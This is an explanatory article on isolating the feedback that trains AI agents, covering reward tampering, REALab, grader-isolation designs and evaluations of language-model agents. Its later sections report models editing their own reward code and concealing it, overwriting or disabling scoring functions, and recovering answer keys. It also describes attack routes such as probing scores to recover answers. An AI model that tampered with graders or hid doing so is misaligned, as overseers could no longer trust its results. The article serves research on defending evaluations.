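# Boxing AI agents: keeping the feedback that trains them out of their reach

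## What tampering is and what a box is meant to prevent

Boxing, in reinforcement learning, means isolating the feedback that trains an artificial agent so that the agent cannot alter it. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number (the reward) that rates them, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Some physical thing has to produce that number and carry it to the learning algorithm: a person filling in a form, a program that counts points, a sensor, or a file. An agent whose actions can affect one of these things may be able to raise its reward without doing its task any better. Researchers call this tampering. "Boxing" also has an older and wider sense, which is confining an AI so that it cannot affect the outside world at all.

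*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020) uses an automated personal assistant to illustrate tampering. The assistant moves a mouse cursor, sends text to applications and asks its user how satisfied they are. Training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did before users said they were satisfied. The designer wants it to serve the user's current preferences, but its behaviour also changes the user. Someone who has come to depend on addictive games wants things that are easy to predict and therefore easy to supply, and gives higher ratings overall. Training can therefore strengthen a habit of steering users towards such games, even if they would never have agreed to it beforehand. The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), mentions that the assistant could take a more direct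 route and turn its user into the sort of person who gives high ratings.

### Feedback and the secure feedback assumption

Feedback is any information that someone gives an agent to guide its learning, such as rewards, satisfaction ratings, approval of a proposed action, or demonstrations of how to do the task. The feedback mechanism is everything, including people, that produces, stores and carries this information. True feedback is what the supervisor or the reward program issued, and observed feedback is what reached the learning algorithm.

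Most work in reinforcement learning treats the two as the same thing. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the agent's actions cannot alter its feedback. In a simulated game the assumption holds by construction, because the score reaches the learner through a channel outside the game world that no move can affect. It also holds fairly well for many robots, which work physically apart from the machines that compute their rewards. The DeepMind group expected it to fail more often as people applied reinforcement learning to tasks where humans must supply the feedback.

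With a human supervisor, "issued" needs a careful definition. The user whom the assistant has hooked on games types in a high rating, which arrives unchanged. Kumar and colleagues still count this as tampering, because they measure the user's reports against the preferences the user had before any manipulation. They reason that altering the function that computes the feedback has the same effect on the learner as altering its output at every step, provided that the learner receives the same numbers. Tampering of this kind is hard to measure, because nobody can look up the rating an uninfluenced user would have given. When a program writes a score to a file, one can compare the score written with the score read.

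Rewards measure how well the agent has done the task, and they are also the data it learns from. Standard theory merges these two roles. The task fixes how well the agent has done, and the agent cannot change that, but the data it learns from is produced by a process in the same world as the agent. An assistant that inflates its ratings changes only that data and leaves the user's affairs in no better order. People often say that an agent in such a case did nothing wrong, since it maximised the reward function it was given. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their work on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that this reply typically assumes the wrong framing.

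### Tampering and reward gaming

Tampering is agent behaviour that makes observed feedback differ from true feedback. It differs from reward gaming, in which an agent scores well on feedback that arrives intact but describes the task badly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of each. In the gaming example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The game counted the targets correctly, but the designers had chosen a poor measure of racing. In the tampering example, which is hypothetical, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward.

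Everitt and colleagues call both gaming and tampering "corruption". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separate them in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* because the remedies differ. A designer can in principle cure gaming by making the reward more accurate. A more accurate reward does not prevent tampering, so the designer may have to strengthen the software and hardware that compute the reward and protect the feedback that trains it. Boxing is a remedy for tampering. It would not have fixed the boat-race score, because even a perfect box would have delivered the same wrong score to the learner.

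Leike and colleagues also list what an agent might interfere with: the human feedback that trains a reward model (a program that has learned to predict what people would approve), the observations that model uses to judge the situation, the code that runs it, and the machine register that holds its output. As an example of interfering with code, they cite the video game *Super Mario World*, where certain sequences of moves make the console execute arbitrary instructions. An agent could in theory use this to give itself a higher score. In 2018 they still called such examples somewhat contrived.

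Real cases can be less clear. An assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen is doing something ordinary and perhaps helpful, but if the larger text makes part of the satisfaction survey harder to notice, the user's answers change. Kumar and colleagues use this case to show that the boundary of a feedback mechanism can be blurred, since the action is mostly part of the task but also alters the feedback. No one would call it an attack, but it is tampering by the definition above.

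*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up and so makes messes on purpose. The robot is gaming its reward rather than tampering with it. Although it physically interferes with the world to raise its score, its reward program counts every mess correctly and that count arrives unaltered. The fault is in the reward rule, which rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up.

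Amodei and colleagues describe a variant that is harder to classify, in which the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. The robot has gamed a bad rule if the designer's rule was to reward what the camera shows, but it has disabled part of the feedback mechanism if the rule was to reward a clean office and the camera only supplied the evidence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) take the second view in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they treat such cases as a separate kind of tampering in which the agent inappropriately influences the information that reaches the reward function without changing the function itself.

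The same authors show with a small grid world why the classification depends on labels that a designer has to supply. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its observed reward is

*R* = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer intends each diamond to be worth *d* = 1 and each rock *r* = −1. But the values actually used are stored in two squares of the grid, and each value flips between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on its square. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If we didn't know that these two squares hold the reward function, they would look like any other squares that affect the score, and the agent would seem to have played perfectly. Everitt and colleagues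 conclude that the standard mathematical description of a task is not enough to identify this kind of tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the feedback mechanism and under what conditions it works as intended. Anyone building a box has to specify the same things before deciding what to keep out of the agent's reach.

The same agent can be prone to both tampering and gaming. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an economy and draws its reward from unemployment, inflation, output and inequality figures. It might tamper with the figures by influencing survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not change. They add that even a long list of indicators will probably omit something important, which the agent would then sacrifice, a case of gaming. Isolating the statistics office from the agent would address only the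 tampering.

### The corrupt feedback model

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that specifies the task. Kumar and colleagues add a set of questions the agent may ask its supervisor, a set of possible answers, and a function that can corrupt the answers before they reach the agent. They call the result a corrupt feedback Markov decision process.

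The world is in state *S*. The agent takes an action and at the same time submits a query *K*. The supervisor, or the program that stands in for one, replies with the true feedback

*D* = δ(*S*, *K*).

The action meanwhile moves the world to a new state *S′*, and what the learning algorithm receives is the observed feedback

*c*(*S′*, *K*, *D*).

In words:

- *S* is everything that is the case before the action, including the user's state of mind.
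- *K* is what the agent asks about. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is simply the action just taken.
- δ is the feedback function, the rule by which the supervisor answers. The designer of the agent chooses it, and may choose rewards, approval, demonstrations or something else.
- *D* is the answer as issued.
- *S′* is everything that is the case after the action.
- *c* is the corruption function, which turns the answer as issued into the answer as received. The designer of the agent does not get to choose it.

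The supervisor bases its answer on the old state, but the answer reaches the learner through the new state, *S′*. The agent's action helps to create *S′*, which makes tampering possible. The secure feedback assumption is that *c*(*S′*, *K*, *D*) = *D* whatever the agent does. A simple failure occurs when some states add a constant to *D* before it reaches the learner. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an agent that can press a button to increase its feedback score. The agent's real performance is the total of the true rewards, which the experimenter uses for evaluation and the learner never sees.

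This model extends an earlier one by Everitt and colleagues, in which the only feedback was reward. They also proved a result that explains why one might protect the feedback rather than rely on a clever learner to discount suspicious readings. Suppose that the robot reads a reward of 1 both in the shower and in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In one possible world, the kitchen reading is right and the shower reading comes from a short circuit, so the true rewards are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower. In another, the kitchen sensor is faulty and the true rewards are reversed. The robot's readings are identical in both worlds. If it spends a fraction *p* of its time in the shower, it earns a true reward of 1 − *p* per step in the first world and *p* in the second. Whatever *p* is, one of these numbers is at most one half, while a robot that knew which world it was in would earn 1.

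The general theorem concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best possible behaviour would earn. If every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent imaginable, and more data of the same kind cannot help. A better guarantee requires some limit on the corruption that can occur. Everitt and colleagues go on to assume one such limit, a set of safe states, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot and have made virtually certain that the readings are right. Boxing can be read as an attempt to make every state the agent can reach safe in this sense.

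The corrupt feedback model assumes that the supervisor always judges the actual state, so it has to treat a covered camera, which spoils the supervisor's information, as if it had spoiled the reply. The model also requires whoever writes down *c* to have thought of every form of tampering in advance.

### REALab

To avoid writing *c* by hand, the DeepMind group built REALab, a platform in which corruption follows from the physics of the simulated world. Its tasks are set in three-dimensional rooms with walls, gates and buttons, where the agent steers a figure and collects apples. A normal simulator of this type sends the score to the learning algorithm through a separate reward channel. REALab has no such channel, so all feedback has to pass through objects in the room, which the agent can move.

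The objects are registers, which store values as physical properties, such as the position of a block. Meters measure quantities in the simulation, such as the number of apples collected so far, and write them to separate registers that the agent cannot read. Feedback providers stand in for the supervisor. They receive the same observations as the agent, can read any register, including those of the meters, and write feedback to the registers from which the agent learns. An experimenter can combine these parts freely. For plain reward learning, one meter records the score, and a feedback provider writes each change in the score to a feedback register. Even this simple setup has two registers that could be tampered with, the one that holds the score and the one that holds the reward.

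The group's most-used register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset. Reading it gives the offset block's position minus the base block's current position, along one axis. Writing a value moves the offset block to that distance from where the base block originally stood. Because reading uses the base's current position and writing uses its original one, the agent can tamper in two different ways.

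If the base block is at 0 and the true reward is 1, the feedback provider sets the offset block at 1, and the reading is 1 − 0 = 1. If the agent pushes the offset block 20 units further before the reading, the learner receives 21 − 0 = 21. At the next step the provider resets the offset block, and the reading is correct again. If the agent instead drags the base block to −20, the reading is 1 − (−20) = 21. At later steps the provider still places the offset block relative to the base's original position, 0, so every reading is 20 too high until something moves the base back.

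| Step | True reward | Reading if the agent pushes the offset by 20 at step 1 | Reading if the agent moves the base to −20 at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In one of the REALab tasks, a small apple is worth 1 and a large one, behind a locked door, is worth 10. Suppose one push on a block changes a reading by 20 units (an invented figure). A single push on the offset block then adds as much reward as two large apples, and moving the base block once, with 100 readings still to come, adds 2,000. An agent trained on plain rewards therefore has reason to neglect the apples, and in the first REALab experiments such agents did.

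Pushing the offset block is like getting one misleading answer out of a human supervisor, while moving the base block is like changing the supervisor's preferences, which skews every later answer. Kumar and colleagues concede that blocks are a very crude model of a person. Moving the two blocks can shift all later feedback by a constant or distort the feedback for one step. A persuasive assistant might, for example, permanently raise the feedback for one kind of behaviour and leave the rest unchanged, which the blocks cannot represent.

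REALab makes the gap between true and observed feedback measurable by recording both the value written to a register and the value read from it. It provides no principled test of whether an agent tampered actively or merely bumped into a block. The definition of tampering used here covers both, because the learner receives the same wrong number either way. But the difference matters for judging an agent's design, so the DeepMind group recommends considering the amount of corruption together with task performance, comparing both with a baseline agent's.

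### Boxing the feedback and boxing the AI

In the older sense of boxing, the box protects the world from a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, and criticises various methods of controlling it. LessWrong's summary page, *Oracle AI*, lists physical security, "also known as 'boxing'", among the paper's topics, along with the danger that the oracle might manipulate the people who talk to it.

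Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a reward, even one as abstract as the score of a board game, must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with broad enough powers could tamper with it there. They suggested isolating the agent from its reward signal with a sandbox, a restricted environment of the kind used in computer security. They also proposed combining several rewards, such as different physical implementations of the same function, and planting trip wires. They did not expect such careful engineering to catch every bug.

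In REALab, Kumar and colleagues use "boxing the agent" to mean isolating the feedback mechanism specifically. They cite both earlier works and a 2020 design by Cohen and colleagues, in which a training episode ends when the door of a sealed room opens. An agent can be boxed in this sense without being boxed in the older one, and vice versa. An agent shut in a simulation with no link to the outside is boxed in the older sense, yet it can still tamper if its reward is stored in a register on the simulated floor. If an agent can use the internet freely, it is not confined, but its feedback may still be on a machine it cannot contact.

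REALab lets the designer box an agent in two ways, by putting registers where the agent will have trouble reaching them and by adding checks against tampering. People have proposed three kinds of safeguards. A barrier is a physical or software obstacle that keeps the agent from reaching the feedback mechanism. A tripwire is a monitored condition that, when met, raises an alarm or stops the agent. A cross-register check compares feedback values held in different places, so a mismatch shows that one has changed.

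## Physical and software barriers around the feedback mechanism

A barrier protects feedback by limiting what the agent can do. In the corrupt feedback model, an agent tampers by bringing about a state *S′* in which the corruption function *c* changes the supervisor's answer, and a barrier prevents the agent from reaching such states. The designer can remove an action, for instance by building a robot without an arm, or leave the action available but stop it from affecting the feedback, for instance by putting a REALab register behind a wall that the agent cannot pass. A barrier doesn't need to recognise tampering or judge the agent's intent, but it has to cover every route to the feedback mechanism, including routes the designer never thought of.

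### Physical confinement and the rule of simple precautions

In their 2012 paper on Oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described a physical barrier in which the AI is kept in a single enclosure and given no manipulators, meaning machinery for moving things in the world. They also advised that simple, inert precautions are safer than clever ones, because the box may have to hold something more intelligent than its builders. Such an AI could find unforeseen uses for a clever device's software or moving parts, but it could do much less with a thick wall.

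The record of software sandboxes supports the rule. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy searched a public database of security flaws for common sandboxing products in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). Every major product they checked had a critical flaw disclosed in the previous two years, and new flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest that many more remained. They were particularly worried about graphics drivers, because these combine very complicated code with direct access to the hardware. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues note in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) that AI agents have since escaped from containers (sealed-off compartments that share one operating system) and found new bugs in virtual machines.

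However, the rule doesn't help a designer decide where to put the wall. An air gap, meaning no physical connection to the internet, is about as simple and inert as a precaution can be. But Babcock and colleagues point out that it does nothing to protect the tests that researchers run on the AI, the systems that monitor it or the hardware it runs on, since all of these are inside the laboratory with it. The feedback comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the agent's work. An air gap around the agent and grader together therefore does almost nothing to protect the feedback, so the wall has to run between them.

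A barrier around the grader needs an opening, because the grader must receive the agent's work and, for programming tasks, usually has to run it. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the known attacks on the grading of coding agents and concluded that a stronger sandbox alone would not have stopped them. The attacks used access that the test designers had granted, and a stronger sandbox would have enforced the same flawed permissions.

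The more a grader does with what an agent submits, the easier it is to attack. In one task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The grader reads the file, up to a fixed size, and compares the moves with the right ones without running anything the agent wrote. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own graders used a number reported by the agent's program to decide how much memory to set aside, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

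Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several different confinement mechanisms so that a flaw in one doesn't open the whole box. Because more mechanisms mean more parts that can fail, they suggest nesting them. An AI can then only start probing an outer layer once it has broken every layer inside it. They also worry about strong but inconvenient barriers, because someone may disable an essential part of a barrier that gets in the way of the work. Researchers will readily accept firewalls and virtual machines, but are unlikely to put their computers somewhere very inaccessible or to limit an AI to a few yes-or-no answers.

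### Separating the grader from the agent

Existing systems for testing coding agents separate the grader from the agent to different degrees. Houlamy and colleagues compared several:

- The Task Standard of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs the scoring code in the same container as the agent and separates the two by giving them different user accounts.
- Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation framework, keeps its scoring program outside the agent's sandbox. But when that program needs to run the agent's code, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent has been working, among whatever files and processes the agent left there.
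- The grader for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, applies the agent's changes in a fresh container. It then reads the verdict from a log that the agent's code can write to.

In all three, the agent cannot simply rewrite the scoring program, but the program takes its measurements in a place the agent's work controls.

Separation works better when the answers are kept outside the agent's workspace. *OpenFinGym* (2026) presents a training environment for agents that make financial forecasts and trades. Each agent works in a container with the training data and the test questions. A separate program on the host machine holds the test answers in memory, receives the agent's predictions and computes the reward, so the container has no answer file for the agent to open.

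The scores returned through that opening can also reveal the answers. Suppose such a grader scored 100 yes-or-no predictions and accepted any number of attempts. The agent could change one prediction at a time and see whether its score rose or fell. After about a hundred attempts, it would know every answer without having breached the barrier around the grader. OpenFinGym takes all of an agent's forecasts in a single submission, which prevents this as long as the agent can submit only once.

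Answers can also reach the agent before it starts work. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes sandboxes in which AI agents build the environments that later train other agents. Builders and trainees have separate accounts, and the system deletes data left over from the building stage so that the reference answers don't reach the trainees. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, hides the project's version history while the agent works and restores it for grading if needed. The history of past and future changes may contain the fix that the agent is supposed to devise. LEGO-RL also limits the agent's network access through a companion process that has higher privileges and that the agent cannot modify.

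Grading after the agent's environment has closed also prevents any program the agent left running from interfering. The designer then has to list which files to pass to the grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) drafts this list automatically by running a known good solution and recording which files the solution changes. If the list is too broad, altered test inputs or helper programs can reach the grader along with the agent's legitimate work.

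### A coding task worked through

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a framework that combines these measures. In one of their tasks, the agent has to extend the interpreter (the program that runs the code) for ABS, a small scripting language, so that it can take every second letter of a text. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must return "ace".

The agent edits the interpreter's source code in its own environment, where it can try the interpreter on expressions it chooses. When the agent has finished, SplitBench shuts that environment down, copies the changed source files into a fresh copy of the original project and builds the interpreter there. A small program called the adapter then runs the interpreter on the test expressions and passes the results out to the grader, which compares them with the expected values.

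| What carries the score | What could go wrong | What isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results, such as "ace" | The agent copies them into its program | Only the grader holds them, and they never enter an environment where the agent's code runs |
| Test expressions | The agent's code passes them on to later runs | The grader releases them after the agent has stopped, into an environment with no network that SplitBench then destroys |
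| Test files and compiled files in the agent's workspace | The agent alters them | SplitBench leaves them behind |
| The agent's source code | It brings unwanted files with it | SplitBench accepts only files from the project's own folders, with limits on their number and size |
| The adapter | The agent's code takes it over | It holds no answers and makes no judgement |
| The results it returns | They are malformed, enormous or attached to the wrong test | They must fit a fixed format and size, and SplitBench itself records which test they belong to |
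| The comparison and verdict | Crafted results crash the grader | The grader runs as a separate process with limits on time and memory, and a crash counts as a failure |
| The final score | The agent uses it to improve its next attempt | It goes only to the people running the evaluation |

SplitBench is for evaluation, so the score goes to people. In training, the score would go to the learning algorithm, and the agent's environment would still not need a copy.

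SplitBench treats the environment that runs the agent's code as already compromised. If the code takes over the adapter and reports that every test passed, the report fails because the grader checks for a specific value, such as the text "ace". To pass, the code has to return the right value for each expression, which for a well-tested task normally means solving it. Only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret, and the grading code can be public. When Houlamy and colleagues had an adversarial model attack the framework, the model found no way through the barrier, but it passed some tasks whose original tests were too weak.

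The separation has exceptions. Many of the converted tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. Rewriting them all would have taken a lot of work and added little, so for these tests SplitBench accepts the result that the original test program reports, even though the agent's code could forge it. Every boundary in the table also depends on the container, so an operating system flaw that let the agent escape would defeat them all.

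The agent's own work remains the hardest thing to isolate, because it has to pass through the barrier to be graded. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a run in which the grader was properly isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, yet gave full reward to a submission whose source code had switched off a check that the grader relied on. Nobody had broken into the grader, but the agent could control whether that check ran.

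### What decides whether a barrier holds

Kumar and colleagues list several things that make tampering easier or harder, including how much a single action can do. How rare a sequence of actions is depends on what counts as one action, so a feedback mechanism that only a rare sequence could disturb may be less safe than it looks.

An agent can be much more likely to tamper by chance when its actions are larger, even if the room and the register stay the same. Suppose that an agent chooses at random among 4 small movements at each step, and that only one sequence of 10 movements reaches the register. Its chance of finding that sequence is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, on each attempt, and roughly 9% over 100,000 attempts. If the agent instead chooses among 20 larger actions, and one of them, "walk to the nearest block and pick it up", reaches the register, the chance is 1 in 20 on each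 attempt, and the agent is almost certain to tamper within the first hundred. These numbers are invented, and real agents don't explore this blindly. Designers have good reasons to use larger actions. Uesato and colleagues observe that a supervisor will find it easier to judge "go to the door" than a long series of motor commands.

Another factor is entanglement, or how much the agent has to interact with parts of the feedback mechanism to do its task. An agent that stacks boxes can do its job without talking to its supervisor, while one that answers the supervisor's questions cannot. When entanglement is low, tampering is very different from the behaviour that accomplishes the task, and training on the task may never lead to it. An agent may tamper by accident when entanglement is high.

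The REALab experiments of Uesato and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. They counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever more than 10 units off. An agent that had learned from the true rewards, and so had nothing to gain from the registers, still tampered by this measure in 6% of episodes. Myopic agents, which maximise feedback only for the current step, did so in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. They tampered when a register lay on their way to the apples but made no detours to reach one, so moving the registers off the route would have worked as a barrier. Ordinary reward-trained agents, which also value future reward, tampered in 78% of episodes and went to the registers on purpose.

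Entanglement also limits what software can isolate. SplitBench can only grade work that it can copy out as a set of files, and Houlamy and colleagues had to exclude 14 of 202 tasks because of the framework's design. Some required the agent to leave a service running, so the work could not be moved out of the environment where the agent had done it. Others set a speed target, which is hard to check when the agent's code controls the environment where the speed is measured.

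Kumar and colleagues also consider how large and lasting the effect of tampering would be. Replacing a ratings system with one that always returns the maximum has a drastic and permanent effect, while nudging users' attention shifts the average rating slightly. A designer can more easily foresee and block drastic tampering, but an agent also gains the most from finding it. A barrier that blocks only the obvious routes may therefore leave many small ones open, each worth less to the agent.

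### Learning from stored data

An agent also cannot tamper with training feedback that was fixed before it could act. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, because the agent learns entirely from data collected before it took any action, and every *S′* in that data is already fixed. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a way to secure the feedback mechanism, and say that it may remove or severely limit opportunities to tamper.

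They expect practical systems to alternate between collecting data, learning from it and acting, which again gives the agent an opportunity to influence its feedback. Suppose the personal assistant's designers train it on 1,000 old conversations. In 10 of them, an earlier system steered the user towards an addictive game, and those users gave ratings of 9 where others gave 6. The new assistant did not cause these ratings, but it learns that recommending games earns higher ones. If the designers never train it again, the harm to its feedback stops there, although it may go on recommending games. If they use the trained assistant to collect another 1,000 conversations and it steers 200 users towards games, the next round of training contains 200 inflated ratings that the assistant caused. The agent cannot change the data within a round, but its behaviour between rounds shapes what it will learn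 from next, as in ordinary reinforcement learning but with a longer delay.

Delay still has some value, since the designers can inspect each batch before using it. Inspection helps only if they can tell an inflated rating from an honest one.

### Registers placed out of the way

In several REALab experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples. When the registers were too far away, the agents did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible. The researchers reported this as a limitation of their platform because they wanted to study tampering, but someone designing a box could see the same result as a success.

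Tampering was still possible in these experiments, despite the distance. The blocks could be moved, and they stored their values in the same way wherever they were. The agents hadn't discovered this, and they could complete their tasks without ever noticing the registers. In the invented example above, doubling the distance to 20 movements cuts the chance of discovery over 100,000 attempts from 9% to about 1 in 11 million, but only for an agent that has to find the right sequence by chance.

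An agent that can work out what would happen if it moved a block might not need to discover tampering by accident. Kumar and colleagues expect more capable agents to find tampering more easily and to recognise more readily when it would increase their reward. They add that real tasks often teach the necessary skills. An assistant that has learned to predict its user's reactions for its ordinary work can use the same predictions to raise its ratings.

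One response is to keep the agent ignorant. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 that this is more practical for a confined AI than for ordinary software, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. They have much less control over what language models learn from, since these models are trained on enormous collections of public text. Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent may already know how its work will be graded, because published benchmark material can end up in its training data.

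An agent's failure to tamper with a distant register is therefore weak evidence that the register is safe. It may show only that this agent did not explore enough to reach the register. A single discovery could be enough to establish tampering, because training then reinforces whatever raised the reward. A more informative test gives the agent the knowledge it might otherwise lack. In their harshest trials, for example, Houlamy and colleagues gave the attacking model the grading code and withheld only the test data.

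## What happened when language-model agents could reach their graders

The agents in REALab had to bump into a register before they could learn to move it, but a language-model agent can often read the code that will score it. Since 2024, developers and outside evaluators have counted how often such agents interfere with their scores. Most of these evaluators and developers call any cheating on a task "reward hacking", which covers both gaming and tampering. Overwriting the scoring code is tampering, while finding the answers and submitting them is gaming, although a barrier around the answers would stop that too.

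### A model that edited its own reward code

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether mild gaming could lead to tampering. Researchers trained a language model in a series of environments, each with a more serious way to cheat. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. They then tested it in a setting they had not used for training, where it could edit a version of its own code to raise its reward.

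The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 attempts, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Anthropic then tried to remove the behaviour. Adding its usual harmlessness training did not significantly change how often the model tampered. Training away the flattery from the early environments reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered more often than the one never trained on the curriculum.

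These are Anthropic's own results, from a setup that made tampering easy. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. They also left the reward code editable, so the experiment shows what a model may do without a barrier but doesn't test one. Anthropic made no claim about how models then in public use would behave in realistic conditions.

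### METR's tasks in 2025

A year later, evaluators found tampering in models that had not gone through such a curriculum. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, behaved on software development and AI research tasks. METR had already tested these tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks hard to cheat on.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct answer, ran o3's program, and checked its result and running time. o3's program found the scorer's answer in memory and returned it, which is gaming. It also switched off a function that the scorer needed to measure time correctly, which is tampering. In a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that judged its solutions with one that always reported success.

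METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rates may differ because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. Seeing the function would make it easier to bypass and might also put the idea of doing so into the model's context. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the scorer, because METR ran the model with different supporting software on the two sets, and the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

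METR also tested whether instructions could do the work of a barrier. It took one RE-Bench task, added different sentences to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each version and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

| What METR added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
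|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fighting Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. With 20 runs per row, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which is too small to tell whether any wording helped.

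Confusion about what users wanted doesn't fully explain o3's cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan in the graphics task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was in line with the user's intentions. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated in the way the models did. METR adds that people occasionally cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late.

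In another set of runs, o3 wrongly assumed that the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these runs as cheating but acknowledged that the label was debatable. The runs suggest that an agent may look for a way to reach the feedback even where the designer has left none, and may disturb other things while looking.

METR's counts are probably too low. It looked for suspicious runs by checking unusually high scores by hand and by having another model read the transcripts. When it compared the two methods on runs by an older model, they found five real cases in total, but only two of those were found by both methods.

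o3 received no reward for any of these scores, since METR was evaluating the model and not training it. METR regards the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in training, where similar tasks presumably did carry rewards. If so, the graders that OpenAI used in training had sometimes paid out for cheating. METR recommends repairing the scoring function whenever a monitor finds an exploit, because punishing the model for getting caught could teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses.

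### What else models learn when they learn to exploit graders

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in training affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero's summary, learning to exploit graders sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

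The same researchers had more success when they told the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the grader, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model then learns to exploit the grader as part of following instructions. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that later research has found gaps in the method. Inoculation prompting also leaves the grader as exposed as before, so the scores remain wrong even if the model's wider behaviour improves.

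Anthropic followed this up in August 2026 by training a version of its Opus model on 80 environments with graders that Anthropic knew could be exploited. The resulting model would even tamper with its reward when it had a task to complete and a score to win. It behaved much more normally elsewhere, and Anthropic's automated audit of its character did not detect the problem. Making a task impossible raised the rate of cheating from 37% to 97%.

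Anthropic ran both experiments, and they gave different results on how far the damage spreads. Both showed that a faulty grader in training can produce a model that cheats when it encounters other graders, so a developer can't treat such a grader as a problem for only one task. The second experiment also suggests that a test may miss the cheating unless it includes both a visible grader and a task the agent can't complete.

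OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied what a model does when its instructions and its grader conflict. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and that this tendency grew during training.

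### Scores that evaluators could no longer take at face value

By 2026, cheating was common enough to affect what benchmarks measured. METR examined an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode in February and March and found that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Rogero writes that it used elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. In March, Anthropic reported that when the same model took a web research benchmark called BrowseComp, it sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. Anthropic documented 18 attempts to recover the answer key, two of which succeeded.

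In June, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used a model to audit 731 runs by the later Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If that judgement is right, an agent with a reported success rate of 60% (an invented figure) would have worked out its own solution in only about 22% of all runs. The agent may still have been able to solve many of the tasks whose solutions it retrieved.

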